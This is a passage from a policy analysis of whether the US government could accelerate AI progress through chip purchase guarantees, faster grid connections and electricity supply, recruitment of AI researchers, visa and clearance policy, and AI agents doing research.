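Private companies already give suppliers a lot of this protection. Alphabet, for example, has $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that have not yet started, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). The purchase commitments were $811 billion in June, after rising by nearly $500 billion in three months. They cover chips, data centers, electricity and content licenses, according to Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026). Alphabet doesn't publish the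 chip share, but if chips made up only a quarter of the current total, that would be about $230 billion, nearly four times what TSMC is spending on new capacity this year.

Suppliers are acting on promises like these. In its first-quarter results, ASML (2026) said that chipmakers were expanding faster, supported by long-term agreements with their own customers. By October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was telling analysts that these commitments had convinced chipmakers that demand would exceed supply through at least 2028. Alphabet has offered guarantees of the kind proposed here, though for electrical equipment. It guaranteed up to $5.7 billion so that other companies could order equipment with long delivery times for its future power purchases, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

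A public guarantee that covered sales through 2028 would therefore mostly duplicate private ones. It could add more by covering later years and the risk of a downturn across the whole AI industry. Private commitments are weakest in such a downturn because the companies that made them would all be trying to cut spending. Alphabet could probably still pay from its advertising revenue, but an AI lab or a company that rents out GPUs might not be able to. The government doesn't depend on AI revenue, so suppliers could reasonably trust its promise more.

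The guarantee would also have to cover companies further up the supply chain. Even with guaranteed sales, TSMC can't equip another fab if ASML has no machines to sell it. ASML and its parts suppliers would need their own reasons to expand production beyond what they have planned. Many of these companies are outside the United States, which makes the arrangement harder to negotiate, but they can still sign contracts with the American government.

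The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize chip manufacturing in the United States, to be shared among many companies over several years. TSMC alone now spends that much in less than eight months. A subsidized plant might also have been built without the subsidy. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, before the Act became law, although it may already have hoped for government support.

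TSMC's plans for Arizona have since grown from $12 billion to more than ten times that amount. The Act doesn't account for all of the increase, because the AI boom came in the same years. Wei says the company is expanding in America mainly because its American customers want it to. He would have reason to say this even if it weren't true, but the customers have certainly been asking for more chips. The Act probably contributed too, since plants cost more to run in America. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, and a subsidy can make up for some of that.

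Even a plant that TSMC would never have built in Arizona without the Act may add little to the world's supply of chips. The Act's purpose was to get companies to build in the United States. At the Arizona ceremony, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that America made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it used, and that he wanted to raise that share to 40% and then 50%. TSMC could help meet this target by putting a fab in Arizona that it would otherwise have put in Tainan. The United States would be less exposed to a war or blockade around Taiwan, which may be well worth the money, but American AI labs would have about as many chips as before. Estimates of the investment the Act brought to the United States therefore need to be adjusted for relocated plants before they can be used to judge its effect on the speed of AI development.

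The delay before a new plant starts producing chips limits every version of the idea. If Congress approved a guarantee in January 2027, TSMC ordered a fab the same month, and construction took about as long as it did for the new Tainan plant, the first wafers would come out in the spring or summer of 2028. Epoch AI assumes about three more months pass between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center, so the extra computing power would start to arrive in the second half of 2028. By then, all four of the new 3-nanometer plants should be running or close to it. A national project that formed in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, would have to start with chips that companies already own or have on order.

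## Could the government bring more electricity online sooner?

A government could probably help sooner by getting electricity to the chips companies have already ordered than by paying for new fabs. Much of the wait for power comes from rules about who may connect to the grid and on what terms, and changing those rules doesn't require building a factory. Federal money has delivered little new power so far. People also disagree about how much a lack of power is holding AI back, since companies can pay for ways around the grid.

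### From a site plan to a powered building

Engineers measure a data center's electricity demand in megawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July 2025 the Department of Energy projected that American electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with about half of the growth coming from data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

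Developers who want steady power within a few years often choose natural gas, and the main delay in building a gas plant is the wait for a turbine. At the end of 2025 GE Vernova, the largest American turbine maker, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, roughly four years of production at the rate it planned to reach in 2026. Customers were paying for places in the queue, so they weren't short of money. The demand is attracting more supply. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the three big manufacturers are expanding production and that a fourth, Italy's Ansaldo Energia, is returning to the American market.

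Electricity also has to pass through transformers, which raise its voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for the user. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. The government can use the Defense Production Act to move favored buyers up the queue. Until factories expand, though, getting a transformer to one project sooner delays another project.

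Before a power plant or a data center can connect, the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the extra electricity. Developers slow this process by submitting projects they later drop. At the end of 2023, proposed power plants totaling 2,600 gigawatts were waiting in American connection queues, according to PV Tech's *US DOE puts US$5.25 billion towards 23GW of grid improvements*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that almost 80% of the projects in the queues had withdrawn before connecting.

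PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, wants to study new power plants and large users together in a 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM told federal regulators in November 2026 that this should be twice as fast as its current process, which implies that the current one takes about two years. But PJM doesn't expect to take the first applications until late November 2027, so the first studies would finish in late 2028. If a study shows that the lines need upgrades, the developer has to wait for those too.

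Upgrades can cost tens of millions of dollars, which a data center can usually afford. A year's delay would cost far more, over $500 million in Carnegie's 100-megawatt example. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, has proposed that its customers share at most $25 million of the upgrade costs for each connection and that the data center pay the rest.

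Permits come from several levels of government. Federal agencies review projects that cross federal land, states issue most air-pollution permits for power plants, and local governments control zoning. A company can offer a town money to accept a data center, but opposition has become strong enough to worry national politicians. The defense-policy magazine War on the Rocks describes a private memo in which the Senate Republicans' campaign arm warned that the issue was hurting Senator Jon Husted in Ohio.

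| Step | Main cause of delay | What federal action could change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Building a gas plant | Equipment | Which buyer gets the next turbine |
| Getting transformers | Equipment | Which buyer gets the next transformer |
| Connecting to the grid | Permission, then equipment for upgrades | How operators study requests and on what terms users connect |
| Getting permits | Permission | Federal reviews, but few state ones |
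| Winning local consent | Permission | Little, except on federal land |

### What federal money and orders have delivered

In April 2026 President Trump declared grid equipment and large energy projects essential to national defense under the Defense Production Act. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) attributes the shortage of grid equipment to limited domestic production, long procurement times, dependence on foreign suppliers and too little investment. Its *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), which covers energy projects more broadly, cites financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers. Both authorize the Department of Energy to buy equipment, promise future purchases and finance production. No. 2026-09 also lets the department pay for permitting work, but that doesn't grant the developer a permit. Neither determination named any projects,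 funding or timelines, as ENR reported in *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

The first large sum went to coal. In June the Department of Energy offered up to $425 million to support 13 coal-fired power plants, according to its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* (2026). The department offered another $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, which won't supply electricity to American data centers.

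In October the Department of Energy announced that it plans to spend up to $50 million on better wires and monitoring for existing transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). The department expects the 48-month project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would. Some of the money may replace earlier federal spending, since the department began using defense funds as an older infrastructure grant was running out (Boudreau, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, 2026).

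The grant looks like very good value. If all 290 megawatts went to data centers and reached them a year sooner, Carnegie's estimate implies that their owners would gain about $1.45 billion, 29 times what the government is paying. Homes and other businesses will use some of the capacity, but the potential gain is so much larger than the grant that data center developers should be eager to fund such upgrades themselves. Utilities own the lines, so developers can't replace the wires on their own, but a rule that made it easy for them to pay utilities for this work might achieve as much as the grant.

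The effect on AI would still be tiny. PV Tech reports that Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2025. An extra 290 megawatts would be 0.4% of that. Even if power were the only limit on AI compute, and compute tripled every year, 0.4% more power would let AI compute reach a given level only about a day and a half sooner.

A larger program called SPARK could matter more. In September the department selected 31 transmission projects to receive $1.9 billion in federal grants, with another $3.35 billion from other public and private sources, according to T&D World's *DOE's $5.25B 'SPARK' Grid Initiative Selects 31 U.S. Projects*. Officials expect the projects to add 23 gigawatts of capacity. By the same generous arithmetic, that would save about 100 days if all of it appeared in 2027 and went to data centers, but neither will happen.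 Transmission upgrades also don't generate electricity, and the utilities might have paid for some of the work without a grant.

Money for equipment factories will take longer to have an effect. The department opened a $237 million program for transformers and other grid equipment on October 30. Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) reports that officials expect to make the awards in September 2027. Manufacturers then have up to a year to prepare and up to three years to expand production, so some factories might not finish expanding until September 2031. The program's $50 million for repairing and reusing old equipment should produce results sooner.

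Federal loans are much larger, but often support projects that already have a customer. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $1 billion loan, closed in November 2025, to help restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner, Constellation Energy, had announced the restart more than a year earlier, with Microsoft committed to buying the power for 20 years. The loan probably made the project cheaper without being the reason for it. The department also lent the utility AEP Texas $3.26 billion for 2,800 miles of transmission lines, The Center Square reported. AEP Texas could probably have borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher interest rate, because it can bill its customers for new lines.

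The Department of Energy can act fastest through emergency orders, because the Federal Power Act lets it require almost any temporary change to how the grid operates. The orders can override environmental laws for 90 days at a time and can be renewed. Since May 2025 the department has used them to stop old power plants from closing. By April 2026 they were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity available at six plants, according to POWER Magazine (2026).

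A plant ordered to stay open doesn't necessarily generate electricity. In March, CT Mirror found that three of the five plants then under orders had produced none since the orders began. The plant in Colorado had a broken valve that its owners hadn't repaired because they were about to retire the plant. Feaster (2026), in *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million*, found that a single plant in Michigan had burned nearly all the coal used under the orders. Its owner sold $221 million worth of electricity and is seeking another $180 million from customers to cover its costs, according to Utility Dive.

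In September a federal appeals court threw out an order that kept the Michigan plant open. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the emergency power covers only grid risks that require an immediate response, and that planned retirements are a matter for state regulators. The other orders blocking retirements now look vulnerable.

Using backup generators could make better use of the existing power supply. Many data centers have generators for blackouts, and the Department of Energy estimated in *DOE Order No. 202-26-06* that tens of gigawatts of backup generation had gone largely untapped. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that the department issued another order in October that lets large users be switched to backup power if necessary. If a data center can leave the grid during a shortage, the grid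 operator doesn't need to reserve a power plant for it in those hours. However, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much anyone had used these generators in emergencies.

| Federal action | Announced | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders against power-plant retirements | About 4.4 gigawatts held open in April | Some power, with nearly all the coal burned at one plant as of June |
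| Orders to use backup generators | Tens of gigawatts potentially available | Unclear |
| SPARK transmission upgrades | 23 gigawatts of added capacity | Projects selected in September, with most work still ahead |
| Virginia and West Virginia upgrades | 290 megawatts of added capacity | Nothing yet from a 48-month project |

### Why Washington can't simply order a connection

Both federal and state rules govern a large data center's electricity supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and the interstate transmission lines that carry the electricity. States oversee local distribution and retail sales, including the utility's sales to the data center, and they decide most questions about where to build. War on the Rocks points out that no institution has authority over both how the wholesale market treats uncertain demand and how retail customers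 share the costs of that demand.

The Trump administration has tried to expand the federal role. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of connecting large users to transmission lines. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose new ones, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The order left out the main Texas grid because it lies mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

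PJM expects a power shortage from 2027, and it had proposed to cut off large new users first in an emergency unless they had arranged matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC did let PJM start a registry of large users. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to make that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

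PJM's November filing would instead let a data center connect sooner if it could cut its use within five minutes and agreed to do so when the grid was short of power. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. PJM has asked for this option to take effect on March 16, 2027. If FERC agrees, some data centers could benefit well before any federally funded transformer factory opens.

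Building on federal land is another way around local objections. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A zoning board is less likely to block a project there. But the project still needs turbines and transformers, and a new transmission line to the site may have to cross land that the federal government doesn't own.

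### Who pays if the demand never arrives

Utilities have to start building years before a data center opens, and some planned ones never open. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a location, so forecasters can count it more than once.

According to War on the Rocks, developers requested more than 30,000 megawatts from the utility AEP Ohio, on top of 12,219 megawatts already under contract. Once they had to pay for studies, about 13,000 megawatts of the requests remained. When AEP Ohio then asked for collateral and binding contracts, developers signed for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original amount. A government that had planned for all the requests would have built far too much.

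Other customers can end up paying for such mistakes. PJM holds auctions up to three years ahead to pay power plants to be available, and it bases the amount it buys on a forecast of peak demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the auction for 2027–28. About $6.2 billion of that came from expected new demand rather than data centers already running. That is more than $90 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it. The estimate largely assumes a fixed supply of power, so it doesn't establish what prices would have been if generators had had time to respond.

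The risk lasts longer with transmission lines, because a utility normally recovers the cost of a new line from its customers over several decades. If the data center the line was meant for never opens, the other customers keep paying for the line unless a contract makes the developer responsible.

In March 2026, the White House got large technology companies to sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to secure their own electricity supply, whether by building power plants or by paying others for the power, and to cover the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that the White House expanded the pledge in July while Congress worked on legislation with similar protections. The pledge shows again that the companies are willing to pay, but it doesn't settle how a state regulator should divide the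 cost of a line that serves both a data center and a city, or what a company owes after canceling a project.

Grid operators are trying to settle some of this by contract. New England's operator, for example, has proposed an exit fee, credit requirements, and a rule that large users wanting guaranteed service must bring new power supply. These terms protect other customers but require developers to have more cash and credit early on, which is easier for the big cloud companies than for a small newcomer.

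The federal government could promise to cover the cost of upgrades that nobody ends up using. Utilities could then start building before developers had signed every contract, which might save a year or more on some projects. But Ohio's experience suggests that the promise would attract many speculative requests unless developers also had to risk their own money.

### Public action that slows construction

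New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in the summer of 2026. According to War on the Rocks, her order was meant to keep New Yorkers from paying for infrastructure that large users might never need. Companies can build in other states, so the country will probably lose less computing capacity than New York does. A project that already has land and a power contract in New York would still lose time by moving.

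Texas has also paused grid approvals. This could affect the national total more, because developers have planned much more data center capacity in Texas than in New York, partly in the hope of connecting quickly.

Some federal decisions work against the effort to bring electricity online sooner. In April the president found that the country had too few transformers and relied too heavily on imports. In August he issued an order letting the Department of Energy block or restrict foreign grid equipment linked to certain foreign entities. The order could cover transformers, circuit breakers, batteries, generators and the systems that keep data centers running through short power cuts, according to the National Law Review (2026).

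The August order may well be justified, since hostile access to grid equipment could be disastrous. It isn't a blanket ban, and the department was still asking for comments on the rules in October. But excluding any equipment will worsen the shortage until American factories expand. Buyers may also delay orders until they know which suppliers the government will allow.

The Department of Energy also canceled three proposed national transmission corridors in August, according to PV Tech. Inside a designated corridor, FERC can sometimes approve a line that a state has refused or delayed. The department gave up one of its few ways to override state objections to new lines when it dropped the proposals.

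State officials have influenced wholesale prices too. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint that led to a limit on PJM's auction prices, and the 2027–28 auction reached that limit. The market monitor estimated that without the limit, customers would have paid about $26.3 billion rather than $16.4 billion. But the limit also weakened the incentive to build power plants at a time when PJM says demand is growing faster than supply.

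### Does power limit AI at all?

Epoch AI has argued that power is unlikely to hold American AI back much, because companies can pay for workarounds such as on-site gas generation. The costs fit that argument. At $2,500 per kilowatt, which would be expensive by historical standards, a gas plant big enough for a 100-megawatt data center would cost $250 million, half of what Carnegie estimated the data center would lose by opening a year late. Even at the maximum price in PJM's auction, reserving 100 megawatts of generating capacity for a year costs only about $12 million.

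Developers are already finding ways to bring more electricity online sooner. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive call electricity the prime constraint on data centers but also describe off-grid power projects and other ways around the usual connection process, according to Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026).

Generating power on-site with gas avoids the connection queue, but a company that orders a large turbine joins the same four-year backlog as the utilities. Smaller turbines, engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries come from other factories, so they can add to the total supply. They usually cost more, but AI companies can afford the extra cost more easily than most buyers.

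A cheaper option is to use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and many of those plants sit idle the rest of the year. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of constant new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. With a 1% cut, it could take on 126 gigawatts. Seventy-six gigawatts is more than Goldman's forecast for all American data centers in 2027.

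A data center would lose very little by accepting such a deal. A 0.25% cut equals switching everything off for 22 hours a year, while waiting a year for a connection means losing 8,760 hours. In the Duke estimate, the cuts last less than two hours on average, and most are partial. A company can pause a training run for that long, or keep it going on batteries and backup generators. Chatbot requests are harder to delay, but the company can send some of them to data centers elsewhere.

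The real potential is probably smaller than 76 gigawatts. The Duke study compared supply with demand across whole regions and didn't check whether local lines could deliver the power to particular sites. Data centers would also have to share the spare capacity with other new users, whose demand the Department of Energy expects to grow by 51 gigawatts by 2030.

The department's own projections are much more pessimistic. They show between 270 and 817 hours of shortage a year by 2030, compared with about eight now, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department presented these figures as a sign that some of the expected demand couldn't connect, rather than as a forecast of blackouts. But even if one flexible data center had to shut down completely for all 817 hours, it would still run for more than 90% of the year, which is far better than waiting for a new power plant.

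The value of a flexible connection depends on its terms, however. The Southwest Power Pool has proposed one service that would cut off users' grid power entirely whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices are often higher than that, so a data center could lose power for far more than a few hours. Few AI companies would want such a connection unless they had their own generators, because their expensive chips would often sit idle.

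There is evidence that some sites have waited for power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. That month, Bloomberg reported that two newly built data centers in Santa Clara, California, were empty because the local utility couldn't yet supply them with power.

These cases show that power shortages delay particular data centers, but not that they limit the country's total compute. If a chip can't go to Santa Clara, its owner may install it in another state. Rising GPU rental prices don't show a national power shortage either, because a shortage of chips would also raise them. Large stocks of unused chips would be better evidence. But chip buyers were still pressing TSMC for more wafers in late 2026, and they would have little reason to do that if they expected the chips to sit unused.

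The possible gain depends on how many chips are idle for lack of power. If 10% of the world's AI chips were, connecting all of them would raise usable compute by 11%, which is about 35 days of growth if compute triples every year. The idle share could grow when TSMC's new plants open in 2027 and 2028, because the additional chips will need data centers with power. If grid operators start offering flexible connections on reasonable terms in 2027, many data centers could be ready for those chips.

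## Could the government add AI researchers?

A government could recruit AI researchers within months, but nearly all the experienced ones would come from other AI projects. Manufacturers can build more turbines once they have firm orders, but it's harder to train people to develop a frontier model. They learn mostly by working on one, and only a few companies have enough chips for that.

Formal training is slow too. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, puts a science doctorate at four to eight years. Some people don't need one, and companies also retrain physicists and software engineers, so the supply of capable researchers does grow. But a new employer can't do much to speed up that growth over one to three years. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old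 who had left his doctoral program. Meta probably would not have offered him so much if it could have trained a substitute in a year.

Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google and Apple in the same hiring drive. This strengthened its new laboratory but left its rivals with vacancies, because the hires moved researchers between companies, much as Anthropic's Colossus deal moved chips from one lab to another. The few hundred core researchers Aschenbrenner expects at a secure site would also be people who already work on AI.

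Suppose a government managed to add 10% to the number of frontier researchers, and methods then improved 10% faster. That speedup is a generous assumption, since extra people often duplicate each other's work or wait for computers. If methods account for half of AI progress, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate, overall progress would be 5% faster, and two years of progress would take about 35 fewer days.

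### Research budgets and researchers' pay

Romer explains with one line of arithmetic why a bigger research budget may not buy more research. If scientists and engineers are the only input, then

E = N × w

where E is spending on research, N is the number of researchers and w is their average wage. If N can't change, 25% more spending raises wages by 25% and adds no research at all. This can happen even when public money has full additionality in dollars. Each public dollar may add a whole dollar to total research spending, and researchers' pay can still absorb it.

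Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994, using the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of American households. Pay rose when spending rose. If the supply of researchers were flexible, higher spending would have drawn in more of them and left their pay about the same. During the defense buildup of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP, and Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

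The gains went to the people defense projects needed. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also did better, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This difference makes the result more convincing, because a general engineering boom would probably have raised pay in both groups. The evidence isn't experimental, though, and the Pentagon was also buying more aircraft in those years, so manufacturers needed engineers for production as well as research.

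Goolsbee wrote in his summary that "a significant fraction" of the federal money had gone into higher salaries, and that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, two thirds to three quarters of the estimated effect is real. Forbes ASAP went further than Goolsbee, reporting that most of the money had gone into salaries. Goolsbee also found that companies without federal contracts had to pay more for the same engineers, so they could afford less research of their own.

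Romer concluded that the federal government should subsidize the supply of scientists rather than the demand for them. He thought universities were limiting the supply. Among white students, 9% entered college planning to major in engineering, but only 5% of graduates had majored in it. Grading may have discouraged some of them. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level math courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in similar English courses. Romer proposed paying universities to raise the share of science and engineering graduates, creating new graduate fellowships, and introducing standard exams to show what students had learned.

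Later evidence supports Goolsbee's point about the short run, but it suggests that Romer was too pessimistic about how students respond over a decade or more. Romer had found no strong trend in computer science degrees through the personal computer and internet booms. By 2018, when the National Academies published *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments*, universities had more computer science students than their departments could handle. Computer scientists' median earnings had risen by 12 to 15% relative to engineers' between 1995 and 2000. The number of computer scientists grew in the 1990s, stagnated, and then rose rapidly from 2013, with people in their twenties responding more than others. This is the ordinary process Freeman and Salzman describe, in which higher demand raises wages and higher wages bring in more workers. In their account,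 employers experience a "shortage" when demand rises faster than people can train, as it did for engineers and physicists during the space race.

A rapid buildup can also hurt researchers' careers if funding growth then slows. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003 and then let growth slow sharply. Van Reenen and Freeman (2009), in *What if Congress doubled R&D spending on the physical sciences?*, found that this caused substantial problems in the job market for researchers and did not fix the poor career prospects that discourage young people from entering science. A student deciding in 2027 whether to spend six years on an AI doctorate would have reason to ask what a national project will fund in 2033.

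None of these studies covers AI labs. Salaries made up most of the research spending that Goolsbee studied, and Romer cites figures of 5 to 7% for equipment's share of university research spending. Frontier labs spend a far larger share of their money on computing. When most of a budget goes to chips, less of it can go to higher salaries, though some would go to higher chip prices instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI research spending as one sign of how far machines are replacing researchers.

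### What would it cost to hire them?

The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. According to the Wall Street Journal, stock compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times as much. Meta's offer to Deitke came to $62.5 million a year, over 300 times the federal limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was competing for the same people, and Meta said such offers went to very few, so we can't infer a typical researcher's pay from these figures.

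Some people will take a pay cut to work for the government. Federal investigators looked at scientists and engineers whom agencies hired in 1987 and 1988 under special rules that allowed higher salaries, and found that about 35% had taken a pay cut, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is the most important project in the world might do the same. But the pay cut would be much larger now, and many researchers can find the same sense of purpose at a lab that pays them millions.

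The pay limit is more a legal obstacle than a financial one. Paying 300 researchers $10 million each would cost $3 billion a year, about 2% of the annual budget of a program that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Congress could create an exception to the limit. The government could also leave researchers on their companies' payrolls or hire them through contractors, which don't use the civil-service pay scale and already run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. But if companies responded with higher offers, they and the government would both pay more for the same 300 people.

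### What only a government can offer

The federal government has several ways to influence the supply of AI researchers, some much faster than others. It controls who may enter the country and who may see classified information, funds much of the country's scientific training, and employs thousands of scientists through the national laboratories.

| Lever | Soonest effect | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
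| Lending national-laboratory scientists | Months | Skilled people, few with frontier experience |
| Visas without an annual cap | Months | Established researchers from abroad |
| H-1B visas | October 2027 | Skilled workers, many early in their careers |
| Security clearances | About eight months per person | Access to secret work, but no new researchers |
| Training more scientists | Four to eight years | New researchers |

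Immigration has supplied a large part of the American research workforce for decades. In 1993, 39% of people in the United States with a computer science doctorate were foreign-born, according to Romer. When universities awarded more science and engineering doctorates between 1986 and 1995, noncitizens accounted for most of the growth. Their doctorates doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while those earned by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

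The think tank MacroPolo studied AI researchers who had papers at a leading conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample is only a rough guide to the staff of frontier labs, since it includes university researchers and leaves out people who don't publish. It still suggests that more than half of the relevant researchers began their training abroad.

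The best-known work visa for such people is the H-1B, which is capped at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for holders of advanced degrees. Khaleej Times' *US proposes hiking H-1B visa fee to over $100,000* (2026) reported that employers registered about 344,000 candidates last year. That was down from 794,000 in 2023 but still about four for every visa. A candidate who succeeds in the next round can start work in October 2027.

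In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers coming from abroad, where employers had usually paid $2,000 to $5,000. By late February, about 70 employers had paid it, for 85 applications. Federal judges in Boston and Oakland have since blocked the fee, according to Reuters' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026). Employers may still have to pay it, though. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that immigration officials intend to collect the money if the courts lift the relevant order.

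A second fee, of $103,265, would affect more people. The first exempted foreigners already in the country who were changing from another visa, such as a student visa, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). The second, still a proposal in early December, would apply to every petition under the cap. National Law Review's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) gives the government's estimate that it would raise $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly $103,265 times the 85,000 places under the cap, so officials seem to assume that employers would fill every place despite the fee.

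Frontier labs may be among the employers least affected by the fee, which is about 7% of what the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025. A rule already in force also favors high pay. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) explains that a candidate at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries in the selection pool, while one at the lowest gets one. Leading researchers can often use the O-1 visa instead, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap. The fee would do more harm to startups and to graduates who have not yet built a strong reputation.

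Two other measures would affect foreign students, some of whom become the next researchers. The administration is considering a $100,000 fee on the program that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for up to three years after their degree. It also wrote a rule that would have limited many foreign students' stays to four years unless they applied for more time, which most doctoral students would have had to do. A federal court blocked that rule on September 14, the day before it would have taken effect, according to Pabian Law (2026).

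A mobilizing government could reverse all of this quickly. It also has an advantage as an employer, because the H-1B cap doesn't apply to government research organizations or universities, and neither would the proposed fee. A public AI laboratory could therefore hire from abroad without entering the lottery. How much this increased the number of AI researchers working for American organizations would depend on where the recruits came from. Someone who moved from Google DeepMind's London office to a laboratory in New Mexico wouldn't add to the total, since they already worked for an American company, but someone who left a Chinese lab would add to it and also weaken a competitor.

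**Security clearances**, by contrast, would reduce the number of researchers available. The government normally grants them only to US citizens, and the highest level, Top Secret, has recently taken around eight months on average. If a secret project could clear only three quarters of the researchers it took from the labs, it would have to expand its remaining staff by a third to get back to the original number, and by more if some of them quit rather than work under those conditions. The government can relax the rules in an emergency. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But a government that mobilized mainly to keep secrets from China would find it awkward to waive the rules for researchers who are Chinese citizens.

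**The national laboratories** are probably the quickest source of people who aren't already working on frontier AI. The Department of Energy says about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff work there. Many of them know how to run very large computers, and physicists have a good record of moving into AI. Companies could already have hired some of these people, but others have stayed because they like public service or their current research. The government could ask them to work on AI without persuading them to leave the laboratories. But it would lose some of their current work, including maintaining nuclear weapons, and most of them would need time to learn how frontier models behave.

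### Can AI agents do the research instead?

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing a program, running an experiment and analyzing the results. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform, with people still supervising. That would be 100 agents for each member of a 300-person core team. An agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and many of the 30,000 may have been doing small jobs, but the number is a rough guide to how much work a small staff can now delegate.

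The agents have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is much easier than having the idea for it, but much of research is this kind of work.

If AI agents can replace researchers, a lab can get more research done by buying more computing power, so the supply of people matters less and the supply of chips and electricity matters more. A national project that couldn't recruit enough experts could run more agents instead, but the chips running them couldn't also be training a model or serving customers.

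The substitution may not have gone that far. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures "patchy" and finds existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmarks, the main source of data, may not reflect what happens in real research. The Decoder reports that checking code by hand has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

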